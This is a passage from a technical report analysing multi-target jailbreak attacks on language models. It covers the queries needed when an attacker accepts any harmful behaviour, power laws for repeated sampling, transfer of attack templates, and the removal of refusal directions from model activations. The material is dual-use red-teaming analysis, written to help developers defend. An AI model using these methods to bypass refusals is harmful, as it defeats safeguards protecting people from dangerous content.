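The meaning of ε is less clear. Kaneko and Baldwin define it as the highest acceptable probability that the attack has still failed after all the queries, but their proof is about the probability that the attacker guesses the hidden property wrongly. These probabilities differ because an attacker could be certain that a model will refuse, and so guess correctly, without having found a jailbreak.

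The bound also fails in a simple case. Suppose the hidden property is the result of a fair coin toss and one reply reveals it exactly. The reply contains one bit, and the attacker needs only one query, but the formula would require at least seven for an error rate of 1%.

The paper doesn't prove the heuristic, because it doesn't define ε as the share of prompts that succeed (T/N in the notation used above). If it did, its formula would match the heuristic, and so would its claim that an attacker who learns almost nothing from each reply needs about 1/ε queries.

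Their experiments, which are more informative, tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, with jailbreaks and with attempts to extract hidden instructions or supposedly forgotten text. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's written reasoning needed a few dozen. When attacks adapted to the replies, the number of queries needed was almost inversely proportional to the estimated information in each reply. This relationship did not hold for attacks that only tried one paraphrase after another.

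This supports dividing by b in the heuristic. It doesn't test the log2(N/T) part, because Kaneko and Baldwin didn't vary the number of behaviours the attacker would accept. However, their judge counted a jailbreak as successful if a safety classifier flagged the reply under any harmful category, so an attack could succeed by producing a different kind of harm from the one requested.

### Any one target or all of them

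Some attackers can change a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, which gives them much finer control than typing a prompt. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) measured how much of this control an attacker needs to dictate the model's output. Fort altered the activations for the first few tokens of a prompt until the model continued with an exact string of randomly chosen tokens. In the Pythia family of models, the attacker had to control roughly 16 to 25 bits of input for each bit of output. Microsoft's Phi-1 was more resistant, requiring 49 bits of input per bit of output.

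If such an attacker would accept any one of T outputs, they have about log2 T fewer bits to determine. If T is 2^10, that is 10 fewer bits of output, which by these figures is roughly 160 to 250 fewer bits of input. In one of the Pythia models, the activations for a single token are 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. So having about a thousand acceptable outputs instead of one would reduce the input the attacker must determine by less than 1% of one token's activations.

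Fort also looked for a single change to the activations that would work on several prompts at once, making each prompt continue with its own chosen string. With one prompt, the change could control about 124 output tokens. With two prompts it could control about 71 tokens each, with four about 34 each, and with eight about 17 each. The total stayed between 124 and 141. This fits the formula

t_max = κfa/n.

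Here t_max is the length of the string the attacker can control for each prompt, n is the number of prompts, and a is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker can change. The fraction of each token's activations the attacker can change is f, and κ is a constant for each model. In an earlier version of the work, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) tested 12 combinations of a, f and n, and all of them fitted the formula.

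In this setting, a multi-target attacker therefore has to determine far fewer bits than a universal attacker. A specific string of 100 tokens takes about 1,560 bits to describe. An attacker who would accept any one of eight such strings has to determine 3 fewer bits, while one who needs all eight, each in response to its own prompt, has to determine about 12,500.

A real jailbreak could behave quite differently. Fort demanded exact strings from small models that had no training in refusal, whereas most attackers would accept a harmful answer in any of a huge number of wordings. A change that switched off refusal wouldn't need to specify the answers, and might work on many behaviours without becoming more complicated. Fort also expects that training a model to resist such attacks would change the number of input bits needed.

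### Can a refusal be salted?

Cryptographers can remove the multi-target advantage by making each trial test only one target. Websites do this by adding a different random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. To test a guessed password against T users, the attacker has to hash it T times, once with each salt. The expected number of hashes goes back to about 1/p. The salts don't need to be secret, and they don't make any single password harder to guess.

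Salts take up space, including in digital signatures, where software often hashes a message with a salt before signing it. Huelsing, Kudinov and Majenz (2025), in *Hybrid-Query Bounds with Partial Input Control*, proved a tighter limit on multi-target attacks of this kind, including attacks by quantum computers. This lets designers use shorter salts, which saves 30 kB in one example that combines many signatures.

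Some ciphers use a public value called an initialisation vector for a similar purpose. Khoo and Tan discuss a guideline that this value should be as long as the key, but find that following it doesn't fully remove the attacker's advantage from having many targets. With AES-128, a 128-bit initialisation vector and 2^20 users, their attack would take 2^120 operations to prepare and 2^116 to carry out. Both are impractical, but fewer than the 2^128 needed to try every key.

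Another option is to use keys so long that the loss doesn't matter. Bernstein (2015) expected an attacker targeting 2^40 AES-128 keys to find one within 2^88 guesses. With 256-bit keys, the same calculation gives 2^216 guesses.

The equivalent of a longer key would be a lower p for every behaviour. If a developer could make every refusal T times harder to break, that would cancel out even the attacker's full T-fold advantage. Salting already has a partial equivalent, because a request for one harmful behaviour is rarely a valid attempt at another. To deal with the exceptions, developers would also have to ensure that an attack method that works for one behaviour, such as a template for malware requests, fails for others, such as weapons. Separate classifiers for different behaviours might help if they had different weaknesses.

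No such defence would have the guarantee that makes salting work. A good hash function gives unrelated results for the same password with two different salts, so an attacker can't use one result to find the other. Developers need almost the opposite from a language model, because they can train it on only a small share of the harmful requests it will receive and rely on it to treat new requests like those. If refusal spreads from one behaviour to another, a method for getting past it might too.

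## How much does an attacker gain by choosing the weakest target?

Refusals vary in strength, so a longer list of target behaviours is more likely to include one that the model refuses only weakly. The attacker's gain depends on how much the refusals vary and on whether the attacker can tell which is weakest. If every refusal were equally strong and each query asked for one behaviour, extra targets wouldn't reduce the expected number of queries.

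### Three costs

Let p_i be the chance that one query obtains behaviour i, and suppose queries succeed independently. Obtaining behaviour i then takes 1/p_i queries on average. The three formulas below are this report's own and follow from basic probability.

- **A named target picked at random** costs the mean of 1/p_i.
- **Trying all the targets in turn** costs about 1 divided by the mean of p_i. If the chances are small, a round of T queries succeeds with probability of about p_1 + … + p_T, so the attacker needs about T/(p_1 + … + p_T) queries.
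- **Attacking only the weakest target** costs 1 divided by the largest p_i.

Suppose a list has ten behaviours, nine with p = 0.0001 and one with p = 0.01. The first row of the table gives the expected number of queries, and the other rows show what happens if the developer strengthens some refusals.

| | Random named target | All targets in turn | Weakest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 9,010 | 917 | 100 |
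| The nine strong refusals become ten times stronger | 90,010 | 991 | 100 |
| The weak refusal becomes as strong as the others | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The effort an attack requires always decreases from left to right, unless all the p_i are equal, as in the last row, where it stays the same. Strengthening the nine strong refusals helps a great deal against named-target attackers but hardly at all against multi-target attackers. Strengthening the one weak refusal makes a multi-target attack much harder.

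The average number of queries needed for a random named target depends mostly on the hardest behaviours. If one of the nine became impossible to obtain, that average would be infinite, but trying all the targets in turn would still take only about 926 queries.

### Finding the weakest target

In the original list, knowing which refusal is weakest saves the attacker about 800 queries. This knowledge can reduce the number of queries by at most a factor of T, because the mean of p_i is at least 1/T of the largest p_i.

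An attacker who sees only plain refusals can't easily learn which target is weakest during the attack. A refusal looks the same whether the behaviour has p = 0.01 or p = 0.0001, and the first success ends the attack. To find the weakest target, the attacker needs other information, such as token probabilities, partly helpful replies, or results from a similar model.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) shows how much such learning can help an attacker choose between attack methods. It tested bandit algorithms, which favour whichever options have worked best so far. When only the ten weakest jailbreaks in the collection were available, three of these algorithms had an average success rate of about 50% across 15 models, compared with about 20% for a naive baseline. But these attackers could apply what they learned to later requests, and a multi-target attacker who stops at the first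 success has no later requests.

The formulas apply only to targets that the attacker wants equally. Developers often protect the most dangerous behaviours best, as Anthropic did when it built classifiers specifically for weapons. This makes refusals more unequal in strength, but an attacker who wants a weapon gains nothing from a weak refusal of insults.

### How the gain grows with the number of targets

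Suppose refusal strength follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In the first example below, log10 p has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of behaviours have a p between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The table shows the typical effort (geometric mean) needed to jailbreak the weakest target, assuming each behaviour's p is drawn independently from the distribution. The last column uses a standard deviation of 0.5.

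| Number of targets | Queries, standard deviation 1 | Queries, standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 290 | 1,700 |
| 100 | 31 | 560 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 240 |

With the wider spread, having ten targets reduces the typical number of queries needed about 35-fold, compared with tenfold in the cryptographic case. Each query still tests only one target, so the reduction comes from finding an unusually weak one. The next two tenfold increases in the number of targets help less, reducing the queries needed by further factors of about 9 and 5.

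These figures assume that the attacker knows which target is weakest. If the attacker has to try all the targets in turn, the number of queries needed levels off at about 700 as the list grows, because a longer list adds many strong targets along with the weak ones. A target named at random would take about 142,000 queries on average, far above the typical 10,000, because a few behaviours are extremely hard to obtain.

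The gain depends more on the rare behaviours with very weak refusals than on typical ones. If a developer could ensure that no p_i was above 0.001, the weakest target would take at least 1,000 queries on average, however long the list. In the wider distribution, about 16% of behaviours are above that limit before it is applied, so a list of ten would have an 82% chance of including at least one. With the limit in place, ten targets would therefore usually be enough to get the full benefit.

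The attacker also gains less when behaviours are similar. If 100 behaviours form ten groups, and the model's refusals are identical within each group, the attacker has only ten independent draws and the weakest target typically takes 290 queries instead of 31.

### How unequal are real behaviours?

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much effort each of 100 harmful requests took on 40 open models. The attack uses the model's weights and works in rounds, each with sampled replies and up to ten optimisation steps. It ran until it had succeeded on every request. The table shows the number of rounds needed for four of the models. The last column is this report's calculation.

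| Model | Median | Mean | Maximum | Maximum ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1.59 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31 | 64.96 | 402 | 6 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 2 | 16.90 | 926 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1 | 4.46 | 316 | 71 |

Some of this variation would occur even if all requests were equally hard. If every round had the same chance of success, the mean would be up to about 1.4 times the median, and the unluckiest of 100 requests would take about five times the mean. GPT-OSS-20B is not far from this pattern. But on MiMo-7B-RL and Mistral-7B, one request accounted for more than half of all the rounds, which is very unlikely to be luck. The comparison is rough because the attack changes its approach as it goes.

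The high means and maxima come from hard requests, which a multi-target attacker can avoid. On Mistral-7B, at least half of the requests succeeded in the first round, so an attacker would have little need to search for the weakest target.

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report success rates for individual behaviours in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train one language model to write prompts that elicit a behaviour from another. They started training against a version of the second model that rarely refused, then moved gradually to the original. Against Google's gemma-4-31b-it with reasoning turned off, the prompts succeeded 50% and 11% of the time for two nerve agents, and about 1% and 0.4% for two illegal drugs.

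For these four rates, the formulas give about 90 queries for a random named target, 6 for trying all the targets in turn and 2 for the weakest. The figure of 90 is uncertain because the lowest success rate is based on only about three successes in 768 replies.

The order also changed when the model used reasoning. Success on what had been the hardest of the four behaviours rose from 0.4% to 11%, while success on one of the nerve agents fell from 11% to 0.3%. Another nerve agent was the weakest target both times, but an attacker who knew the weakest target in one setting might still guess wrongly in another.

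These query counts exclude training, which used 25,600 prompts and cost about $50 per behaviour. An attacker using this method would have to choose a behaviour before paying for training, so knowing the weakest one in advance would mainly reduce the number of training runs.

Burzyński and colleagues also chose these four behaviours because they were hard. Before the main training, about 5,100 attempts at each had all failed against the original model, which suggests a success rate below about 0.06%. When they tested 48 behaviours on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, they could elicit many without the main training. A multi-target attacker would start with those, so the four hard behaviours probably understate the range of difficulty.

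*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) estimated the whole distribution of success rates across 400 harmful requests for some of the models it tested. The attack added random noise to the model's internal representation of each request. The success rates fitted a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as in the example above. For the four models trained to follow instructions, the standard deviation of log10 p was between 0.24 and 0.82.

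With ten targets, a spread in this range would mean that a typical target takes about 2 to 18 times as many attempts as the weakest. With 100 targets, it would take about 4 to 110 times as many. An attack needs at least one attempt, so the larger gains are possible only if a typical target takes many. In Biroli's tests, typical requests took only about 16 to 80 attempts, so the gain could not have reached 110 times.

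The judge also affects the measured spread. When people checked a sample of one model's replies, they found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The bell curve still predicted results well with the stricter judge, but the estimated strength of refusals changed.

Biroli argues that a wide spread in difficulty across requests can make a model safer against an attacker who makes many attempts, because a few requests remain very hard to get answered. The spread also leaves some requests easy to get answered. That may be acceptable if the goal is to keep average success low, but it is bad for a developer worried about multi-target attackers, who need only the easy requests.

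### Repeated sampling and power laws

Best-of-N jailbreaking sends randomly altered versions of a request until one works. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried this with 159 harmful requests on models that are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 41% of the requests within 100 attempts each, and to 78% within 10,000. They found that the share of requests obtained, S, roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts, N:

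−log S = aN^(−b).

Here a and b are constants for each model. Once most requests have succeeded, −log S is close to the share that still haven't. If b were 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve that share.

This power law is surprising, because repeated attempts at a single request should succeed faster. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain that the power law comes from averaging over requests with different values of p.

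After N attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those whose chance of success per attempt, p, is below about 1/N. If the share of requests with p below any small value x is proportional to x^b, the share that has not yet succeeded is roughly proportional to N^(−b). The chance that a given request has still not succeeded falls exponentially with N, but the average across requests falls as a power law because the easy requests soon succeed and mostly hard ones remain.

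Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, add a term for attacks that weaken every refusal. In their formula, the share still resisting after k attempts is approximately

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

Here C is a constant, ν depends on how many requests are close to the hardest, and μ depends on the hardest requests themselves. If some requests almost never succeed, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the hardest request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, μ is about 0.01, and after 1,000 attempts each request has less than a 0.005% chance of having failed every time.

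Halder and colleagues found this change from a power law to exponential decline when they added adversarial text to requests sent to Llama-3.2-3B. A stronger commercial model still roughly followed a power law under attack. They conclude that the form of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

Biroli disputes both parts of this account. In tests on small open models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred, rather than staying constant. Biroli attributes the exponential decline to the limited number of requests in the test. Once all the easier requests have succeeded, the average depends on the single hardest request, and the chance of failure on one request always falls exponentially. The decline began earlier in smaller random subsets of the requests, as expected if this explanation is right.

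Biroli's model also made better forecasts than a method that assumed a true power law. When fitted to results from up to 100 altered versions of each request, it predicted the share of requests still refused after as many as 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2. The power-law method was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on another. But Biroli used random noise, whereas Halder and colleagues used optimised adversarial text, so these tests don't show that the exponential decline in Halder and colleagues' results was an artefact. Testing a larger set of requests could help settle this, because the decline should begin later if the size of the test causes it, but at about the same point if the attack does.

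The exponent matters less to a multi-target attacker than this debate might suggest, because it describes the hardest requests and the attacker needs only the easiest. If an attacker makes N attempts at each of T targets, the expected number of successes is T × S, which reaches one when S is 1/T. When Hughes and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet each of their 159 requests once, unaltered, they got a harmful answer to one of them (0.6%). A multi-target attacker could therefore have succeeded with at most 159 plain queries, while about 35 of the requests had still not produced a harmful answer after 10,000 altered versions each.

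These calculations also assume that each attempt is different. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the difference must come from random changes to the prompt or randomness in the model or its defences. If a fixed prompt always gets the same reply, sending it 1,000 times counts as one attempt. The paper recommends checking how many distinct replies the attack receives. In its main tests, 97% to 100% of replies to a typical behaviour were distinct, but different wording alone doesn't prove that the attempts are independent.

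### Forecasting the weakest target

A developer who has tested only a hundred requests may want to predict how weak the weakest refusal will be among thousands. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the share of requests on which the attack would succeed after 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text and 4.6 across text, images and audio, and the forecasts tended to be too low for models that ended with high success rates. These forecasts cover more attempts at the same requests, so they don't predict how weak the weakest refusal would be in a longer list.

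Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address that problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular unwanted behaviour, and forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. This corresponds to predicting the largest p_i on a long list from a short sample.

Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p into the score −log(−log p). Among the highest scores in the sample, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Extending that line gives the score that only one query in 10,000, say, would exceed. Converting that score back always gives a probability between 0 and 1. They report that such forecasts can work for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested.

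The wider bell curve above illustrates the kind of forecasting error to expect. The weakest of 10 targets typically takes 290 queries, and the weakest of 100 takes 31. A line through these two points on the converted scale gives a forecast of about 8 queries for 1,000 targets, but the correct figure is about 6. For 10,000 targets, the forecast is about 3.5 and the correct figure is about 1.4. The error grows because the true relationship is slightly curved. A real forecast would also have sampling error, since it depends on a few of the highest scores.

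The forecast also requires the larger set to resemble the sample. If the sample contains no requests in a particular language, for example, it may not reveal that refusals in that language are unusually weak. A new jailbreak can change the success rates, and a skilled attacker doesn't choose requests at random. A forecast from ordinary requests may therefore not accurately predict how weak the weakest refusal is under attack.

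### When the targets are models

An attacker can also choose among models instead of behaviours. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (Xiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who wants a particular harmful answer and doesn't care which model provides it. This attacker gains nothing from a longer list of behaviours but can benefit from having more models to try.

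The tests covered four open models from different families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GCG, the suffix search that Zou and colleagues used, succeeded on 24% to 46% of requests, depending on the model, and 75% of requests succeeded on at least one model. The table also shows results for ReMiss, an attack that trains a program to generate suffixes, and results when the models were protected by SmoothLLM, a defence that sends several randomly altered copies of each prompt. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how often an attack would succeed on at least one model if the outcomes on the four models were independent.

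| Attack and defence | Best single model | Any of the four | Any, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no added defence | 46.2% | 75.0% | 82% |
| ReMiss, no added defence | 86.5% | 92.3% | 98% |
| GCG, with SmoothLLM | 26.9% | 46.1% | 54% |
| ReMiss, with SmoothLLM | 38.5% | 61.5% | 71% |

The actual success rates are lower than they would be if the models failed independently, which suggests that some requests are hard on all four models. Adding models also helps the attacker less when one is already weak. ReMiss succeeded on 86.5% of requests against Mistral-7B alone, so other models could add at most 13.5 percentage points.

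The overlap is greater between closely related models. Xiang and colleagues attacked two sizes of LLaVA-1.6, a model that accepts images, and succeeded on 16.7% of requests against one and 34.3% against the other. They succeeded against at least one of the two on 38.9% of requests, compared with the 45% or so expected if the outcomes were independent.

They also designed an attack for this situation that trains one prompt generator for each model and encourages each generator to specialise in the requests it already handles well, since only one has to succeed. Against the four text models, this raised the success rate from 92.3% to 100% without added defences, and from 61.5% to 76.7% with the SmoothLLM defence.

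Part of the advantage may come from making more attempts. Attacking four models takes about four times as much work as attacking one, so a fairer comparison would give the single-model attacker four attempts at each request. Repeated sampling can help a lot even on one model. But if a model's p for a request is close to zero, more attempts will achieve little, whereas another model may have a much higher p.

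An attacker who would accept any of T behaviours from any of M models has up to T × M combinations to choose from. The effort required then depends on the weakest combination, which may involve a model that the strongest developers neither built nor control.

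## Does breaking refusal for one behaviour break it for others?

How much an attacker gains from having many targets depends on how often a method that breaks one refusal also breaks others. Suppose an attacker picks an attack template at random and uses it to ask once for each of 100 harmful behaviours, and each request has a 1% chance of success. If the requests always succeed or fail together, the chance of obtaining at least one behaviour is 1%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

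### The effective number of targets

The effective number of targets is the number of equal, independent targets that would give the same chance of at least one success as the real, correlated set:

effective number = ln(1 − P_any) / ln(1 − p).

P_any is the chance of obtaining at least one behaviour, and p is the average chance for a single behaviour. If P_any is 10% and p is 1%, the formula gives 0.105/0.01005, or about 10. This attacker is about as likely to obtain at least one behaviour from the list of 100 as from a list of ten independent behaviours, each with a 1% chance.

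That result could arise if nine in ten templates never worked and each of the others had an independent 10% chance of obtaining each behaviour. The table compares this case with the two extremes.

| How successes are related | At least one of 100 | All 100 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| One template in ten has any effect | 10% | 1 in 10^101 | about 10 |
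| They are independent | 63% | 1 in 10^200 | 100 |

In every row, a template obtains one behaviour on average. Correlation concentrates those successes in fewer templates, which helps an attacker who needs one template that works for every behaviour but hurts an attacker who would accept any one behaviour. The effective number also depends on the attacks used to measure it, because the same refusals might fail together under role-play and separately under translation.

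The attacker can need all 100 queries to reach the 63% chance in the bottom row, and would have the same chance by sending 100 independent templates for a single behaviour. Correlation only makes it wasteful to keep using a template that has failed. If new templates take no effort to produce, the attacker can switch after every failure and will need about 100 queries on average in all three cases, whatever T is.

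### When templates are expensive

A good template can take a lot of work to develop, and then the attacker has a reason to try it on more than one behaviour. Let F be the cost of making a template and m the cost of trying it on one behaviour. If the attacker tries each template on K behaviours on average, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is P, the expected cost of the first success is

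(F + mK) / P.

The next table shows this report's own calculation for the same three cases. In it, making a template counts as 50 queries and each trial counts as one.

| How successes are related | Named target | Any of 100 targets | When to give up on a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 5,100 | 5,100 | after 1 behaviour |
| One template in ten has any effect | 5,100 | about 780 | after about 20 behaviours |
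| They are independent | 5,100 | about 180 | after all 100 |

Extra targets can greatly reduce the effort a multi-target attack takes, even though each query asks for only one behaviour, because the attacker gets more use out of each template. This benefit disappears if each template breaks either all the refusals or none of them.

The calculation is different for an attacker who wants many behaviours. If a method works on all of them, obtaining n behaviours costs F + mn, or F/n + m each, where F is the one-off cost and m is the added cost per behaviour. Burzyński and colleagues' attack, described earlier, cost about $50 per behaviour because it trained a new attacker for each one. If, to use invented figures, a shared attacker cost $500 to train and $5 per behaviour to use, it would be cheaper from the 12th behaviour onward. A multi-target attacker who stops after one success would spend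 less with the $50 attack.

Somebody else may already have paid F, however. Once a working template is public, a named-target attacker only has to pay m.

### Do attacks work on behaviours they weren't built for?

GCG, the suffix search by Zou and colleagues, can produce a suffix for one request or a general suffix for use on any request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists success rates for both kinds on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The models tested are now old.

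| Model | General suffix | Suffix made for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 20.0% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 5.5% | 36.0% |

On the Qwen models, the general suffix worked nearly as well as suffixes tailored to each request, and it didn't require a new search each time. On Llama-2 70B, it succeeded less than a sixth as often as the tailored ones. Transfer between behaviours therefore depends heavily on the model. But even a 5.5% success rate on a list of more than a hundred requests yields several successes, so a multi-target attacker could have used the general suffix on any of these models.

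An attacker model can be trained once for many requests and still adapt its prompt to each one. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) describe one version, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization, in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. A small language model proposes prompts, a judge scores the replies, and the small model learns from the scores. The researchers trained it on 60 harmful behaviours and tested it on 40 others, with up to 512 replies from the target model for each behaviour.

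The attack was the strongest of those compared on most models, for both the training behaviours and the held-out ones. The paper also reports that training was inexpensive and that the cost per behaviour, including training, was considerably lower than for existing methods. This is good evidence that an attacker can pay F once and benefit on new requests. However, the 100 behaviours were split so that every category of harm appeared in both the training set and the 40 held-out behaviours. The test therefore doesn't show that an attacker trained only on fraud would succeed with weapons.

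Automated judges also overstate how well attacks transfer. Limbach and colleagues had people check the replies and found that the judges had overstated success rates by up to 213%, which would turn a true rate of 20% into 63%. Their attack still beat the strongest alternative by a wide margin in the human ratings.

### A single direction for refusal

Attacks might transfer if a model uses the same internal mechanism to refuse everything. Arditi and colleagues looked for such a mechanism in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average.

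The result is a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. They calculated one for every layer of the model and for several positions just before the reply, then kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, and x is an activation, they removed the direction with

x′ = x − (r · x)r,

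where r · x measures how far x points along r. The formula leaves everything else in x unchanged.

With the direction intact, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When it was removed, refusals fell sharply and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. For the largest model in each family, removing the direction changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by no more than 1.4 percentage points.

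T has almost no effect on the difficulty of this kind of attack. The attacker needs access to the model's internals and has to do some work to find the direction, but can then ask for anything on the list, so named-target, multi-target and universal attackers all need about the same effort.

There are some exceptions, such as the altered Llama-2 70B when it had its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). On HarmBench, it gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of requests with this prompt, compared with 62.9% without it. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the model could no longer refuse in its usual way but still followed the system prompt's instruction to avoid harmful content. However, anyone who can edit the model's activations can also delete the system prompt.

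The method was also designed to find what different refusals have in common. The harmful instructions came from four mixed collections, and averaging them would hide anything specific to a single topic, such as drugs or hate speech.

Attackers who can only type prompts may be interfering with the same refusal direction. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) measured how strongly it was active in four models under six different jailbreaks. Each jailbreak weakened it in most cases, by up to 83%. This helps explain why one template can work on unrelated requests. It doesn't prove that weakening the direction caused every success, because a prompt that disguises a harmful request probably changes many activations at once.

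### Does each kind of refusal have its own direction?

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned harm, such as hate speech and help with crime, while others had nothing to do with safety, such as declining an incomplete question or a request for something the model can't do.

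They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a space with this many dimensions would score close to 0. Typical scores were between 0.4 and 0.6, from which they concluded that different refusals have distinct directions. But the most distinct directions were the ones unrelated to harm. In Gemma-2-9B, the direction for general harmful requests scored only 0.13 against the one for incomplete questions. The six categories of harmful or disallowed content scored between 0.51 and 0.92 against each other. The highest score, 0.92, was between hate speech and crime, and is about what two estimates of the same general direction score when made from different samples.

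For multi-target attacks, it matters more whether removing one category's direction also stops the model from refusing requests in other categories. The table shows what share of previously refused requests each model no longer refused, across seven categories of mostly harmful content.

| Direction calculated from | Qwen-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad selection of harmful requests | 92.4% | 95.7% | 64.5% |
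| Crime only | 57.0% | 17.8% | 34.3% |
| Hate speech only | 6.3% | 0.6% | 9.6% |

Joad and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that directions from individual categories transfer poorly. A simpler explanation for some of them may be that the direction didn't work well even on its own category. Hate speech made up roughly a seventh of these requests, so a direction that switched off only hate-speech refusals should have scored about 14%. The hate-speech direction scored less than that on all three models, so its low scores are weak evidence on whether refusals for different categories are separate.

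The choice of example prompts seems to matter as much as the category. The broad selection in the table came from the WildGuardMix dataset. On Gemma-2-9B, the direction calculated from that selection stopped 75.8% of refusals across all 11 kinds, while another direction calculated from the same dataset stopped only 1.8%. The published results are also inconsistent. The main summary says a direction built from an even mix of all 11 kinds stopped 70% to 87% of refusals, but the detailed tables give an average of 35% to 46% for that mix and attribute the higher figures to other selections.

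One well-chosen direction stopped most refusals of harmful content in all three models. In Gemma-2-9B, it stopped only 25% of the refusals of incomplete, impossible or similar requests. Refusals of harmful requests and refusals of requests the model can't fulfil seem to use different mechanisms, and a malicious attacker is interested only in bypassing refusals of harmful requests.

Joad and colleagues also found that adding any of the 11 directions strongly enough made a model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. One produced statements that the model wasn't human, while others produced moral objections or legal disclaimers. To see why, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, programs that break activations down into thousands of simpler features. They listed the 1,000 features most associated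 with each kind of refusal, and nearly 900 appeared on all 11 lists. With lists that long, some of the shared features may have little to do with refusal, but the result fits the idea of a common core with variations for each topic.

### Several directions in newer models

Removing a single direction doesn't always stop a model from refusing. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) removed up to five directions at once from Qwen3, a family of models that reason before answering. A language-model judge then counted the harmful requests that each model answered.

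| Model | Original | 1 removed | 3 removed | 5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing up to ten random directions from the two larger models had no effect, so the results aren't just due to damaging the model. Other ways of finding a single direction reached at most 23% on the 8B model and 6% on the 14B model.

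Size can't be the only reason refusal seems more complex in the 14B model, because Arditi and colleagues got harmful answers to 78% of HarmBench requests from the much larger Qwen 72B by removing one direction. Qwen3 is newer and was trained to reason, and either difference might matter. The search may also have missed the important directions in the 14B model. Winninger tested few models and warns that changing the judge's instructions can change the scores.

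A model with more refusal directions doesn't necessarily have more independent targets. Removing the same five directions from the 8B model stopped most refusals, whatever the request was about. If each behaviour had its own direction, removing five should have stopped refusals for only a few behaviours. An attacker has to do more work to disable refusal in a model with several refusal directions, which raises F, but may still get access to many behaviours at once.

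Winninger also tested a method that groups harmful prompts by topic and finds a direction for each group. On the 4B model, removing one of these directions gave a success rate of 45%, and removing five gave 91%. The main method ignored topics and reached 92% with five directions, so the increase may not mean that refusals differ by topic.

### Why refusals might share a direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the shared direction to how developers train models to refuse. Training examples pair very different harmful requests with very similar replies, many of which begin "I'm sorry" or "I can't". Each example pushes the model's activations towards producing the reply's first word, so if that word is always the same, all the examples push in much the same direction.

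The argument uses a quantity called stable rank, which roughly measures how many directions share the variation in a set of data. For the first words of the training refusals, it is

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common word).

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with the same word and 16 if refusals begin with 16 equally common words. Labunets predicted that more varied openings would spread refusal over more directions inside the model, making it harder to remove by deleting a single direction.

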